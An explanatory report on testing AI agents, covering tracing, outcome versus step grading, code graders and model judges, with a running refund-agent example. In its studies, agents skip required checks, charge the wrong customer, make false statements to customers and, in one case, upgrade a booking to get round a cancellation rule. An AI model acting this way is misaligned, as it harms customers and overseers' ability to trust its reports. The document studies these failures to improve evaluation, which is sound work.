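Marius Buleandra of Anthropic traced a nine-point gain to a harness defect. According to Arize, the gain came partly from row limits that the newer model wrote into its database queries. The default OpenTelemetry fields would have shown both models calling the same database tool, so Buleandra needed the text of the queries to find the cause.

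Explaining the race condition at Explyt required a much smaller record. The trace in *AgentLens* included the name of the error, ConcurrentModificationException. Java programs typically raise this error when code changes a collection while other code is still going through it. The error pointed to the software that ran several tool calls at once, not to the model. An error name is small, contains no customer data and is part of OpenTelemetry's default record, so some harness faults are visible even in a sparse trace.

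The third case is harder to settle. The model Kimi K2.6 came last in the *AgentLens* ranking, scoring 28 out of 100 overall. Judge reviews of its tool use found malformed arguments in 20 of 21 runs. In most of these runs, an extra unnamed layer surrounded the arguments, so the tool could not find the fields it needed. *AgentLens* attributes this to a parsing fault at OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many providers. The tools generally worked once the extra layer was gone.

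That is a good reason not to treat the score as a measure of Kimi's coding ability. But the model may have contributed to the problem. In 15 of the 21 runs, the agent sent nearly the same malformed call again after an error message had named the missing fields. Determining whether the model or OpenRouter added the layer requires a trace with both the model's raw response and the tool call that the software extracted from it. Many traces keep only the extracted call, so a reader can find a malformed argument but can't tell where the error was introduced.

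All three cases became public because the traces were interesting. They show that a score can be badly misleading, but not how often this happens. Nobody reports how many hours people spent reading traces that only confirmed the score.

### What a complete trace still leaves unexplained

Even with full traces, the diagnosing agent in Chen and colleagues' experiment missed the decisive step in 70% of failures. When it wasn't given the task's correct result, which an engineer investigating a live failure may not have, it missed 74%. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until many steps later, and early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, one of the multi-agent systems. There, the diagnosing agent found the decisive step 8% of the time when it fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third.

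Newer models did no better when Zhu and Pu tested them on the same failures. But Zhu and Pu cut the middle out of any model request longer than 3,000 characters, which could easily have removed the decisive text in some runs.

Part of the 70% probably arises because it can be unclear where a run went wrong. When the experts first labelled the steps independently, their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They resolved uncertain cases by discussion. A diagnosis that differs from the official label may therefore still be reasonable.

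An engineer can also find the right step without learning why the run failed. In Ortiz's refund, the decisive step is arguably the model call in span 4, where the model chose the bank card. That call's input explains the failure, because the harness had cut it short. An engineer who identifies the step but doesn't check its input will try to fix the model's behaviour instead of the truncation.

A trace can't fully show why a model made a choice. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and recording it can be useful where the provider makes it available. But this reasoning may leave out what actually led to the choice, and sometimes there is none to record.

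Engineers shouldn't rely on the model's stated reasons when they can run an experiment. For Ortiz's refund, the team can change the harness to give the model the full policy, then run the scenario ten times with each version. If the refund goes to the gift card only when the model receives the full policy, that is much stronger evidence than any explanation the model might write.

### The cost of recording everything

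Full traces grow quickly because each model call usually receives the whole conversation so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, ten calls receive 55,000 tokens in total, although only 10,000 are new. At about four bytes per token, the shop's 400 trials would still take up only 88 megabytes. But at the same rate, a single run of a coding agent that makes 100 calls would total about five million tokens.

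A team can avoid most of this duplication by storing each message once and recording which messages each model call contained, and in what order. The record also has to show any text the harness cut. If it points only to the full policy, an engineer reading Ortiz's trace will wrongly believe that the model received the gift-card rule.

Tracing software can introduce the same error. OpenTelemetry warns that messages may be too large for the systems that store traces, and it allows tracing software to shorten them. An engineer who finds half a policy in the trace can't tell whether the harness or the tracing software removed the rest. The tracing software should mark every cut and store the original length.

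Privacy is a bigger obstacle than storage for live conversations. A refund trace can contain a customer's name, address, purchases and complaints, and copies may end up in a monitoring system that many employees can search. OpenTelemetry describes three options:

- Record no instructions, messages or model outputs, which is the default.
- Record them directly on the spans. This suits test environments, or live systems whose trace storage meets the privacy rules.
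- Store them separately and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because the separate store can have stricter access rules. It has yet to define a common way to write the references.

Pre-release tests largely avoid the privacy problem, because Ortiz is an invented customer with an invented order. The team can record everything she writes and everything the tools return. It should still remove access keys from tool arguments and check that scenarios rebuilt from real incidents contain no real names.

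For live traffic, removing only the personal details is probably better than removing all content. Ortiz's name and address have nothing to do with why the refund went to the wrong card, but the payment methods, amounts and policy text do. Zhu and Pu's results don't show how this kind of filtering would affect diagnosis, because the single kinds of field they removed from their artificial traces didn't include personal details, and on the TraceElephant failures they compared only full content with none. Filtering would hide the cause whenever a personal detail is the cause, for example if the agent confused two customers with the same surname. Replacing each customer's name with a consistent code would keep them distinct.

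### When complete tracing is a requirement

A single database query can show that a refund went wrong, and a gate can block a release on that result without a complete trace. To decide what to repair, or whether the agent was at fault, a team needs a trace that records what each step received and produced, what the tools returned, and which versions were running. The experiments give the strongest support for recording inputs and tool arguments, which OpenTelemetry leaves off by default.

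Full recording should be a firm requirement for test runs. The data is mostly invented, the volume is usually manageable, and a failure that occurs in one trial out of 20 may not recur when an engineer reruns the scenario with better recording. A trial that fails without a usable trace still counts against the release, but the team may have to run many more trials before it can explain the failure.

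For live conversations, a reasonable minimum is enough information to rebuild the situation as a scenario. In Ortiz's case, that means the order, the payment methods, the wording of the request with personal details removed, the policy in force and the version of the agent. The shop can then repeat the conversation in a test environment and record everything there. This won't work for failures that depend on a timeout or an unusual sequence of replies that the team can't reproduce. For actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as large refunds, the shop has good reason to keep the full content in restricted storage for a limited time.

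## Whether to grade the result or the steps

Once a team records every step of a run, it has to decide whether the steps should affect the score. Suppose the shop's agent verifies Maya Ortiz's identity and refunds $40 to her gift card, as the scenario requires, but never checks the delivery date. She was owed the money because the kettle arrived 12 days ago, within the shop's 30-day limit, but the agent had no evidence of that.

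This trial passes a check on the database. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) studies runs like it, in which an agent bypasses a required check and gets the right result only because the circumstances happened to be favourable. A team could fail the trial, or it could leave the grader alone and rely on the paired scenario in which the kettle arrived 42 days ago. Such pairs work well for any omission the team has thought of, so the reason to grade steps is to catch the omissions it hasn't thought of.

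### Outcome checks, step checks and partial credit

An outcome check compares the environment at the end of a trial with what the scenario requires, such as one $40 refund to the gift card. A step check examines the trace and may require a tool call, forbid one, or restrict its arguments.

An ordering constraint is a step check on the order of events, such as "verify identity before any refund". It is much looser than a fixed sequence. Five different tool calls have 120 possible orders, of which this constraint allows 60 and a fixed sequence allows one. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives some ordering constraints from the tools themselves. If one tool needs an input that only another tool can supply, the other tool has to come first. *AgenTest* drops the constraint if the customer could supply the input directly, as Ortiz could with her order number.

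Partial credit gives a trial a score between complete failure and complete success. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, with later subgoals depending on earlier ones. An agent that fails at the ninth subgoal then scores higher than one that fails at the first, although neither completes the task.

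Agents that differ on partial credit can be nearly equal on full success. GPT-5.6-Luna completed 93.2% of the feasible subgoals and Claude Opus 5 completed 85.6%, but they finished 74.4% and 75.7% of whole tasks. Partial credit shows how far failed runs got, but it is a poor basis for releasing a refund agent, because an agent that verifies the customer, finds the order and then refunds the wrong card has completed most of its subgoals.

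Subgoals also seem easier to grade than individual steps. The best model judge in the study agreed with people 94.1% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6% for independent human reviewers. It scored 74.7 out of 100 on whether a single step had made progress, while the reviewers scored 94.1.

### IBM's test of two business skills

In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, Vo, Doshi and Sheinin (2026) measured how often runs with the right result contain other deviations. Their agent, built at IBM, divides a company's revenue among nine software applications according to the processor time, memory and traffic each one uses. It writes the result to a database that other agents rely on.

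The study covers two skills. The Revenue skill performs this division, and the Productivity skill also collects costs and calculates each application's ratio of revenue to cost. Each skill had a longer and a shorter version of its instructions. Vo and colleagues ran both versions in two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with three models: GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran each of the 24 combinations ten times, for a total of 240 trials.

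The pipeline has five stages:

1. It records the agent's inputs and every tool call, with arguments and results.
2. A separate script queries the same live data sources and calculates the correct values. The script doesn't use the agent's run, so the agent's mistakes can't get into the answer key. The live data may change between the run and the grading, however.
3. The pipeline fills in test templates with the values for that run. A template can require one usage query per server per day without naming the servers or dates. This matters because fixed answers go out of date. Had the team frozen the most common expected values for the Productivity skill, at least one would have been outside its tolerance in 80 of 120 trials.
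4. Graders check the final numbers, the rest of the final state, and the steps. The step checks cover the choice of tools, their arguments, the order of the main phases, and whether the queries covered everything they should. Most are code, with a model judge for arguments that can take several valid forms, such as database queries.
5. The report groups failures by root. The team has recorded in advance which checks depend on which others. If the agent stores the wrong usage figures, the checks on later calculations may fail too, and the report lists them under the storage failure.

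Vo and colleagues counted the deviations that remained after two tests of the result. The narrow test covers only the final numbers, which are revenue for one skill and revenue, cost and productivity for the other. The broader test has seven checks per skill and also covers other stored values, totals and the structure of the response.

| Test of the result | Trials that passed | Passing trials that failed another check |
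|---|---|---|
| Final numbers | 175 of 240 | 162 (93%) |
| Seven final-state checks | 164 of 240 | 151 (92%), all on steps |

The broader test makes the finding more convincing because it is now less likely that the finding only reflects a weak test of the result. Grouping by root also shortened the reports, since the average trial failed 6.34 checks, which the pipeline traced to 2.65 roots. Nobody verified that these roots were the real causes, so they are only suggestions about where to look first.

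### How many of the deviations mattered

Vo and colleagues don't rate the severity of the deviations, but some look important. Of the 162 trials, 66 missed a required phase or tool, and 106 had inconsistent data or numbers outside the final values; a trial can be in both groups. In 24 Revenue trials, the agent continued without reading its stored data back from the database, a check that could reveal a failed write.

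Other deviations were probably harmless. In 71 of the 240 trials, the pipeline flagged a tool as "irrelevant", though it was sometimes one of the harness's own utilities. Removing this check left the figure of 162 unchanged because all of those trials had also failed another check. Some deviations exposed gaps in the instructions. When applications share a server, there may be no defensible way to split the memory between them. The test required the agent to store zero, but the instructions did not specify what to store.

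The number of checks also makes the headline figure less surprising. The Revenue suite has 97 checks beyond the seven on the final state. If each of those 97 failed independently in only 2.4% of trials, about 90% of trials would fail at least one. All 120 Revenue trials had the correct revenue, but all 120 failed some other check. A gate that required every check to pass would have blocked every version, including the best one.

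The step checks are more useful for comparing versions. With Claude Opus 4.8 in Codex, the average share of Revenue checks passed fell from 95.5% under the longer instructions to 83.7% under the shorter ones. The final revenue was right every time, so checking only that result would have shown no difference. Part of the fall may be unfair to the agent, because the shorter instructions left out many requirements about exact output and warnings. But a team that shortens its instructions would want to know that the agent now works differently.

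Each skill also had only one set of applications, one revenue figure and one two-week period. The 240 trials therefore provide a lot of evidence about how these agents vary on two tasks, but much less about how common such deviations are elsewhere.

### Broken rules that the database doesn't show

Quan and colleagues provide stronger evidence that step deviations can be real faults, because two of the authors reviewed every run of their system. They tested the airline, retail and telecom agents from τ²-bench with two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. Their system, AgenTest, works in four stages:

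1. A model extracts business rules from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and general knowledge of the business. It splits them into 551 specific rules, of which reviewers judged 88% correct. Each states the conditions, the customer's request and the required behaviour.
2. The system finds or creates records that meet the conditions and gives a simulated customer the matching facts. This worked for 504 rules.
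3. The simulated customer makes the rule difficult to follow, for example by consenting before the agent has listed the details, or by asking for a change to somebody else's booking.
4. Code checks the tool calls and the database, and a model judge checks what the agent and customer said.

The agents broke 89 rules with DeepSeek and 121 with Qwen. Among runs with a confirmed fault, the final state alone did not reveal the fault in 60% of the DeepSeek runs and 59% of the Qwen runs. This includes the 42% and 37% that left the database unchanged. The rest changed the database to a state that a correct run could also have produced.

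In one example, a customer, Alice, asks for an extra bag on Bob's reservation, and the agent adds it and charges Bob's card. The database looks valid because Bob could have requested the same thing. But a scenario written for Alice would require Bob's reservation to stay unchanged, so an ordinary outcome check would catch the fault. An outcome check can't catch an agent that changes a booking before the customer agrees if the customer would have said yes. Since outcome checks can catch cases like Alice's, the 60% figure probably overstates how much a well-written set of scenarios would miss.

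The figure also comes from tests designed to provoke faults. When the simulated customer behaved normally, the DeepSeek agents broke only six rules, compared with 89 in the full test.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for violations in ordinary τ-bench runs. A model judge checked whether agents had followed the policy, described it accurately, reported data correctly, done what they said they did, respected the customer's wishes and answered questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs failed at least one of these checks, depending on the model and the domain. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline runs and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them.

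In the airline runs, 24% to 35% of these violations were actions that broke the policy, depending on the model, and many others were false statements to the customer rather than skipped checks. Counting violations changed which model looked better in retail. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% on results alone, but only 16% of its runs were both successful and free of violations, compared with 27% for Kimi. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their all-or-nothing test treats a minor violation like a dangerous one, so the reversal doesn't establish that Kimi would do less harm.

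### Dependency graphs and root causes

Grading every step can produce a long list of failures, because one early mistake spoils everything that uses its result. Guo and colleagues address this in *AgentEval* with a dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from each step to the steps that use its output. IBM's graph links checks that people wrote beforehand, whereas this one links the steps of the run. The algorithm has four parts:

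1. It builds the graph from the trace and sorts the steps so that each one comes after those it depends on. It unrolls repeated attempts into separate steps.
2. A model judge scores each step from 1 to 5. The judge receives the outputs that the step relied on, but not their scores.
3. A step fails if its score is below a threshold, which is 2.5 for tool arguments and 3 for everything else.
4. If any step that it directly depends on also failed, the algorithm blames the one with the lowest score. Otherwise it marks the failed step as a root cause.

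Suppose Ortiz has two orders and the agent looks up the wrong one, calculates a refund from that order's prices and confirms the amount to her. Scoring the steps separately could report three failures. The graph shows that the confirmation depends on the calculation and the calculation depends on the lookup, so an engineer starts with the lookup. The rule can also hide a fault, because if the agent had also added up the prices incorrectly, the algorithm would still identify the lookup as the cause.

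The system can combine the step scores into a form of partial credit. If *q* is a step's score and *w* is one plus the number of later steps that depend on it, directly or indirectly, the score for the run is

$$Q = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i/q_i}$$

Low scores reduce this average sharply, especially when they come early. A three-step run with two perfect scores of 5 and one score of 1 gets 1.7 if the first step failed and 3.0 if the last one did. Giving early steps more weight makes sense for diagnosis, but in a refund the late step often moves the money.

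Guo and colleagues compared three ways of grading on 150 cases, in which human experts had rated 987 steps and marked 195 of them as failing.

| What the judge graded | Share of failing steps found | False-alarm rate | Correct root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 0.41 | 0.08 | Not applicable |
| Each step separately | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Steps with their dependencies | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.72 |

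The 0.41 is low because the table counts failing steps, and a grader that reads only the final output never inspects most of them. A single bad run could contribute several failures to the count, since 63% of the failing steps across the full set of 450 cases had inherited their fault from an earlier one. The 0.41 therefore doesn't mean that such a grader would miss 59% of failed runs.

The difference between 0.67 and 0.89 is more informative, because both methods used the same judge and scoring criteria. The extra recall presumably comes from showing the judge the information each step had, since the algorithm assigns blame only after a step has failed. The advantage also grew with run length, from 15 percentage points in runs of three or fewer steps to 28 in runs of six or more. The 0.72 on root causes is fairly close to the 81% agreement between human annotators.

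The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and the judge was GPT-4o, all of which are now old. Current agents make fewer simple mistakes and current judges are stronger, so the numbers may not apply to newer models, but the idea of judging a step in light of its inputs probably still does.

### When step checks reject good work

An experiment by Quan and colleagues supports Anthropic's objection to fixed sequences, which is that agents often find valid routes nobody foresaw. The researchers ran MANTRA, another test generator, which applies fixed rules to the sequence of tool calls. It reported 281 violations with the DeepSeek agents, of which the reviewers confirmed 16. Part of the mismatch arose because MANTRA's instructions barred agents from asking for confirmation, while the reviewers didn't fault them for asking or for going ahead. Even so, a team would soon stop reading reports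 that were so rarely confirmed.

A check can also apply a real rule too literally. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tests a model that reviews an agent's actions and blocks those that seem to break the policy. In one airline task, the reviewing model required a formal offer of insurance, with cost and benefits, after the customer had already declined insurance. The agent passed all four trials of that task without the guard and two with it. In another task, the reviewing model checked for an exact word when the rule required only the customer's clear agreement. The guard helped elsewhere, and on one task it raised passes from three to four.

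Sometimes people disagree about what a rule permits. *Soteria* (2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which a customer wanted to cancel two flights. The agent upgraded one reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both without the required checks. The benchmark gave full credit. *Soteria* treats the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But the final database matched the one the benchmark expected, so the benchmark's own solution apparently includes the upgrade. A step check can't settle this kind of dispute, but it can flag the dispute for someone who can.

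### Required safeguards and expected routes

*AgentTrustCI* (2026), which tests agents written in Java, gives an example in which an agent searches a catalogue and then fetches the right product, although its contract allows only a direct fetch. The workflow's owner has to decide whether the extra search is acceptable, because that can't be settled from the correct result alone.

A useful test for each of the refund agent's steps is whether skipping it could cause harm in another case that would look the same to the agent. An agent that doesn't look up the delivery date can't tell a late request from a valid one, so the lookup is a safeguard. Fetching the policy before asking for the order number is only an expected route.

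The choice between grading the result and grading the steps also depends on the tools. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) distinguishes tools that enforce the policy from tools that check only whether a request is well formed. If the shop's refund tool rejects late refunds, an agent that skips the date lookup gets an error instead of issuing one. If the tool refunds any valid order, the lookup is the only protection against late refunds.

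Counts of near misses are hard to interpret unless we know whether the tools refuse forbidden changes. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that in successful runs, an ordinary agent made 25.4% of its changes to airline records and 47.6% of its changes to retail records without first doing a lookup that the policy required. Those rates are high, but some of the tools might have refused a forbidden change anyway. Quan and colleagues recommend moving rules about ownership, argument values and order of calls into the tools where possible. For the shop, this would be safer than a step check because it would also protect real customers.

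An agent can pass every step check and still produce a bad result. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step is acceptable but the whole breaks the policy. Suppose refunds over $100 need a manager's approval and the agent pays $150 as two refunds of $75. Each refund passes its own check, and only a check on the total finds the problem.

The shop could divide its checks like this:

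| Observation | Type of check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount, item or payment method | Outcome | Fail the trial |
| Refunds add up to more than the approval limit | Outcome | Fail the trial |
| Refund before the identity check | Required order | Fail the trial, even if the customer was genuine |
| No delivery date lookup | Required step | Fail the trial, unless the refund tool enforces the limit |
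| Policy fetched after the order | Expected route | Ignore |
| Same order looked up three times | Efficiency | Report the trend |

### What would settle the dispute

Evidence is lacking on whether step deviations predict later harm. Guo and colleagues found that runs which departed from the expected structure failed 2.1 times as often as the others, but they point out that this is only an association. An unexpected tool result, for example, may cause both the departure and the failure.

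To learn whether skipping a check is dangerous or harmless, the shop could take the scenarios in which an agent skipped one and still got the right result, change the one fact the check would have revealed, and run them again. For Ortiz, the paired scenario already does this. If the agent now pays a refund it should refuse, the omission was dangerous. If it finds the date another way, or the tool blocks the refund, the step check was stricter than necessary. The shop could repeat this for each kind of deviation and keep only the step checks whose failure predicts a wrong result.

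Live records would give more direct evidence. The shop could record which checks the agent skipped in each conversation and see whether those conversations were followed by more complaints, corrected refunds and fraud reports. It should compare similar requests, since difficult ones probably produce both more deviations and more complaints. To reliably detect a rise in harmful results from 1% to 2%, it would need roughly 2,300 conversations with the deviation and as many without it. A busy shop could collect that many for a common deviation, such as a skipped date lookup, but it would have to rely on the experiment for rare ones.

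## How rule-based checks and model judges work and go wrong

After the shop decides what to check in Maya Ortiz's refund, it needs a grader for each check, such as a coded rule for the payment and a model judge for the clarity of the explanation. Rules and model judges fail in different ways, so a team has to test them differently.

### What code can check

Anthropic's guide lists the main kinds of code grader. In the table, the examples for test runs and static analysis (inspecting code without running it) come from coding agents, and the other examples come from the refund agent.

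| Kind of check | Example | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | The closing message contains "gift card" | Passes "we can't refund your gift card" |
| State query | The database holds one $40 refund for order 7315 | Fails a correct refund stored as "40.00" when the rule expects "40" |
| Test run | The project's tests pass after the agent's fix | Passes a fix that breaks something the tests don't cover |
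| Static analysis | The new code has no type errors or known security flaws | Passes tidy code that does the wrong thing |
| Constraint on arguments | The refund never exceeds what the customer paid | Passes a $70 refund for a $40 kettle |
| Limit on turns or cost | The conversation ends within ten turns | Fails a patient reply to a confused customer |

Most scenarios need several of these. In *AgentLens*, the checks can require that certain files changed and others did not, count text patterns in messages or tool arguments, run the project's tests and build, or look for errors with the code editor's analysis. A scenario passes only if all its checks pass, so small errors add up. If each of five independent checks wrongly fails 2% of sound runs, almost 10% of sound runs fail. Anthropic also describes weighted scoring, where the combined score must reach a threshold. The shop could require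 every check that concerns money to pass and use weights for the rest.

A rule always gives the same verdict on the same trace, but the overall score can still vary between runs. AgentLens ran one mid-range model five times, and the formal checks caused 60.5% of the variance in its overall score, although they are only one of the score's six parts. The agent finished some tasks in one run but not in the next, and a pass/fail check turns each such change into a full point gained or lost.

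### GroundEval's state contract

GroundEval, the system behind Flynt's contracts, is the most developed rule-based grader. It works in three stages:

1. An adapter runs the agent normally and records its tool calls, the evidence they return and the answer. Software drafts a contract from this run.
2. A validator flags drafts that can't work, such as a required search with no places to search. A person then reviews and corrects the contract.
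3. On later runs, code compares the trace and the answer with the contract and with a log of what really happened. The agent answers in fixed fields, such as "exists: false", so no model has to interpret its prose.

Flynt applies this to three types of question. "Silence" questions ask whether something failed to happen, and the agent must search the listed places before it answers no. "Perspective" questions ask whether a certain employee could have known something on a certain date, so the only records that count are those the employee could access by then. "Counterfactual" questions ask whether one event would have happened without another, and the agent must find both events and the mechanism that connects them.

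Each run gets an answer score *A* and a score *T* for the evidence path. If *v* is the rate at which the agent's tool calls break rules on access or dates, the combined score is

$$S = (w_A A + w_T T)(1 - v)^2$$

The weights depend on the type of question. For Silence questions, the answer has a weight of 0.3 and the path 0.7, because a guess of "no" will often be right. If half of the calls break a rule, the score falls to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. But one forbidden lookup in 100 calls lowers the score by only about 2%, so a team should block a release directly on a serious violation rather than rely on the score.

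In Flynt's main example, an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to say whether an employee had created a particular page on a given day. It said no, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. The answer score was 0, the path score was 0.273 and the combined score was 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191. Two model judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, scored the same answer 0.90 and 0.85.

This is limited evidence against model judges, because the two models received only the question and the agent's written answer, not the trace or the correct result. A simple comparison with the answer key would also have failed the run. The example shows that a judge can't verify a search without a record of it, but it doesn't show that a judge with the trace would have missed the problem.

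Across 96 questions, the agent unexpectedly scored lower with search tools than without them on two of the three question types: 0.063 against 0.220 on Counterfactual questions, and 0.359 against 0.487 on Silence. Partial evidence may have misled the agent, or the answer keys may sometimes reward a guess. Low scores on those questions are hard to interpret until someone finds out which explanation is right.

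### How rules go wrong

A rule can run exactly as written and still encode the wrong requirement. One Perspective question asks whether Patty, who works in HR, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The answer key lists "no" as correct because her role can't open meeting transcripts. The agent answered yes, partly because Patty had attended a meeting with both of them. Flynt counts this as confusing attendance with permission. But people know what was said in meetings they attended, whether or not they can open the transcript. The rule is right for a question about what Patty was allowed to read, but too narrow for one about what she could have known.

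The same run suggests that the scoring code may also have a fault. The run recorded seven access violations, which should have reduced the combined score, but the reported score of 0.230 is just the weighted path score (0.6 × 0.384) with no further penalty. A deterministic grader will repeat a mistake like this on every run, so identical verdicts don't show that the rule is correct.

In one well-known case, the grader for CORE-Bench rejected valid answers. This benchmark gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95%. Anthropic's guide uses the change to illustrate the effects of grading faults, ambiguous tasks and a restrictive agent harness. The benchmark team's own account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports that changing the harness to Claude Code raised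 the score from 42% to 78%. Correcting the grading of eight tasks and removing one impossible task, whose dataset was no longer online, then raised it to 95%.

So about two thirds of the gain came from the harness. The new harness was not better for every model, since the older Opus 4.1 scores 51% with the original harness and 42% with Claude Code on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard.

The grading fault came from the range of accepted answers, which the team calculated from three manual runs of each paper's code. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so an answer that differed only by rounding failed. A minimum tolerance would have prevented this. Anthropic gives the example of a grader that rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991….

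Nobody noticed the grading errors at first because the best agents scored only about 20% when the team built the benchmark. Stronger agents later reached the affected tasks and also found valid methods that the team hadn't expected. A company whose agent passes 38 of 40 scenarios should therefore suspect the graders at least as much as the agent for the two failures. It should also read some of the passing runs, because reviewing only failures can reveal runs that were wrongly failed but not runs that were wrongly passed, so the resulting corrections can only raise the score.

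Rules can pass bad work too. According to the CORE-Bench account, τ-bench once counted empty responses as successful. The shop could easily make this mistake when the correct outcome is no refund, because an agent that crashes immediately leaves the database in the required state. Requiring a closing message that explains the refusal would prevent this. Anthropic describes a similar problem in tasks written by METR, where the instructions asked agents to reach a stated score but the grader required them to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

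Teams can find many of these faults before they run an agent. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task and confirming that it passes every grader. The guide on hamel.dev recommends at least one passing and one failing example for every condition in a rule. For the Ortiz scenario, the shop could save a correct run, a run with no refund, one with a $45 refund and one with a refund to the bank card. It could then test the rule on all four in a moment, without any model calls.

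### How a model judge works

A model judge's prompt contains the criteria, the evidence and the required answer format. The judge returns a verdict, usually with reasons. The main choices are how to express the criteria, how many to put in one prompt and how much of the trace to include.

A rubric describes what each score means. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores every step of an agent's run for relevance to the goal, efficiency, use of information and checking of results. Each criterion has five levels, and each level has about two examples of behaviour written specifically for the task, which makes roughly 39 examples per task and 12,541 across the 320 tasks. When four different models used these rubrics as judges, their scores had an average correlation of 0.81.

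That is good agreement, but it doesn't show that the scores are right, since models can make the same mistakes. Correlation also ignores constant differences. If one judge scored every run 0.2 lower than another, their scores would correlate perfectly, but the lower-scoring judge would fail many more runs at the same threshold.

In the hamel.dev guide, Husain and Shankar recommend pass-or-fail judgments over rating scales. Raters disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and they choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions. To record partial success, a team can split a criterion into several yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent gave each of five required facts.

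Anthropic, like Husain and Shankar, prefers a separate judge for each criterion. A verdict on a broad criterion is hard to act on, and a judge can miss a fault altogether if no criterion covers it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's judge scored conversations on intent, brand voice and personalisation. Reviewers who read the transcripts found 30 recurring faults, and the judge had no criterion for half of them, such as losing track of the cart or mishandling the customer's confirmation.

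The judge's written comments often described these faults anyway. In 220 test conversations, it produced 114 notes about the cart or the confirmation step and filed 113 of them under brand voice. None of the notes blocked anything, because the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, not to the judge's scores. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword, so the count shows how the judge categorized them, not how many were correct. Adding criteria for the cart and the confirmation step would help only if the team also connected the scores to the gate.

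Anthropic also suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, so that it doesn't invent a reason. The team then has to decide how to score an unknown. Counting it as a pass would reward an agent whose traces are vague. The shop could send unknowns to a person and report their share for each version, since a sudden rise may mean the trace is missing a field it used to have.

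The evidence in the prompt matters as much as the criteria. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tests judges that decide whether a value in a tool call is correct. In one example, an agent correctly uses a vehicle identifier from an earlier tool result. The judges' input omits that result, and all four judges reject the identifier. The judges tended to accept values stated in their input and reject values that were not. When the researchers hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value visible, no judge did better than chance. Larger judges had the same weakness, but supplying the full history reduced it for values from earlier steps.

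A judge needs the order record to check a refund amount. If Ortiz writes that the kettle cost $45 but the record shows $40, a judge given only the conversation may well accept the wrong refund. To decide which parts of the trace a judge needs, Husain and Shankar suggest removing one piece of evidence at a time and comparing the verdicts with human labels.

### Pairwise comparison and small trained judges

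A pairwise judge compares two runs of the same scenario and decides which is better. This can reveal differences too small to change a score. In AgentLens, the judge compares two runs on one criterion at a time. Its main evidence is a previously written review of each run, and it uses the traces only to confirm details.

Pairwise verdicts, however, show only how one version compares with the other. If both versions refund the wrong card in the same way, the correct verdict is a tie, so a release gate that relied only on comparisons would miss the fault for as long as the baseline had it too.

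Large judges are expensive to run on every conversation, so some companies train small models for a single criterion. *Introducing LangSmith Tuned Evaluators, starting with Perceived Error* (Broekhuizen, Karkhanis and Trivedy, 2026) describes one that LangChain launched in August 2026. It detects signs that a user thought the agent had made a mistake, such as a correction or a repeated request. LangChain reports that it beat every frontier model in the company's benchmark, cost up to 82% less and saved some early customers 98%. Results can take up to 12 hours once a conversation is ready for grading, so the evaluator suits monitoring better than a release gate.

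LangChain's *Building a 100x Cheaper Trace Judge with Fireworks* (June 2026) explains how the company trained an earlier version of the judge. The company trained an open model, Qwen-3.5-35B, on 707 conversations with an assistant that answers questions about software documentation. It then tested the judge on other conversations with that assistant and on conversations from Fleet, a product for building agents.

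| Judge | Accuracy, documentation assistant (178 conversations) | Accuracy, Fleet (184 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| Qwen after training | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| Claude Opus | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.9% | 89.1% |

Training clearly improved the judge, even on a product it had not trained on. The claim that it beats frontier models is weaker, because GPT-5.5 did better on the documentation assistant and the judge's lead over Claude Opus on Fleet is about one conversation. The "correct" labels came mostly from panels of models, and people decided only when two panels in a row could not agree. The June version read only the messages, not the tool calls, so it would miss a refund to the wrong card unless the customer complained.

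### Position, length and self-preference

A pairwise judge may favour a run because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure this, the AgentLens team ran each comparison twice with the order reversed. Let *s*(A, B) be the judge's average preference for the second agent when A comes first. If order has no influence, reversing the agents changes only the sign. The real difference between the agents and the effect of order are then

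$$\text{difference} = \frac{s(A,B) - s(B,A)}{2}, \qquad \text{order effect} = \frac{s(A,B) + s(B,A)}{2}$$

For the pair Claude Opus 4.7 and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the two scores for the end result were −0.39 and 0.35, which gives a difference of −0.37 and an order effect of −0.02. Across two pairs of agents and five criteria, no order effect was larger than 0.04.

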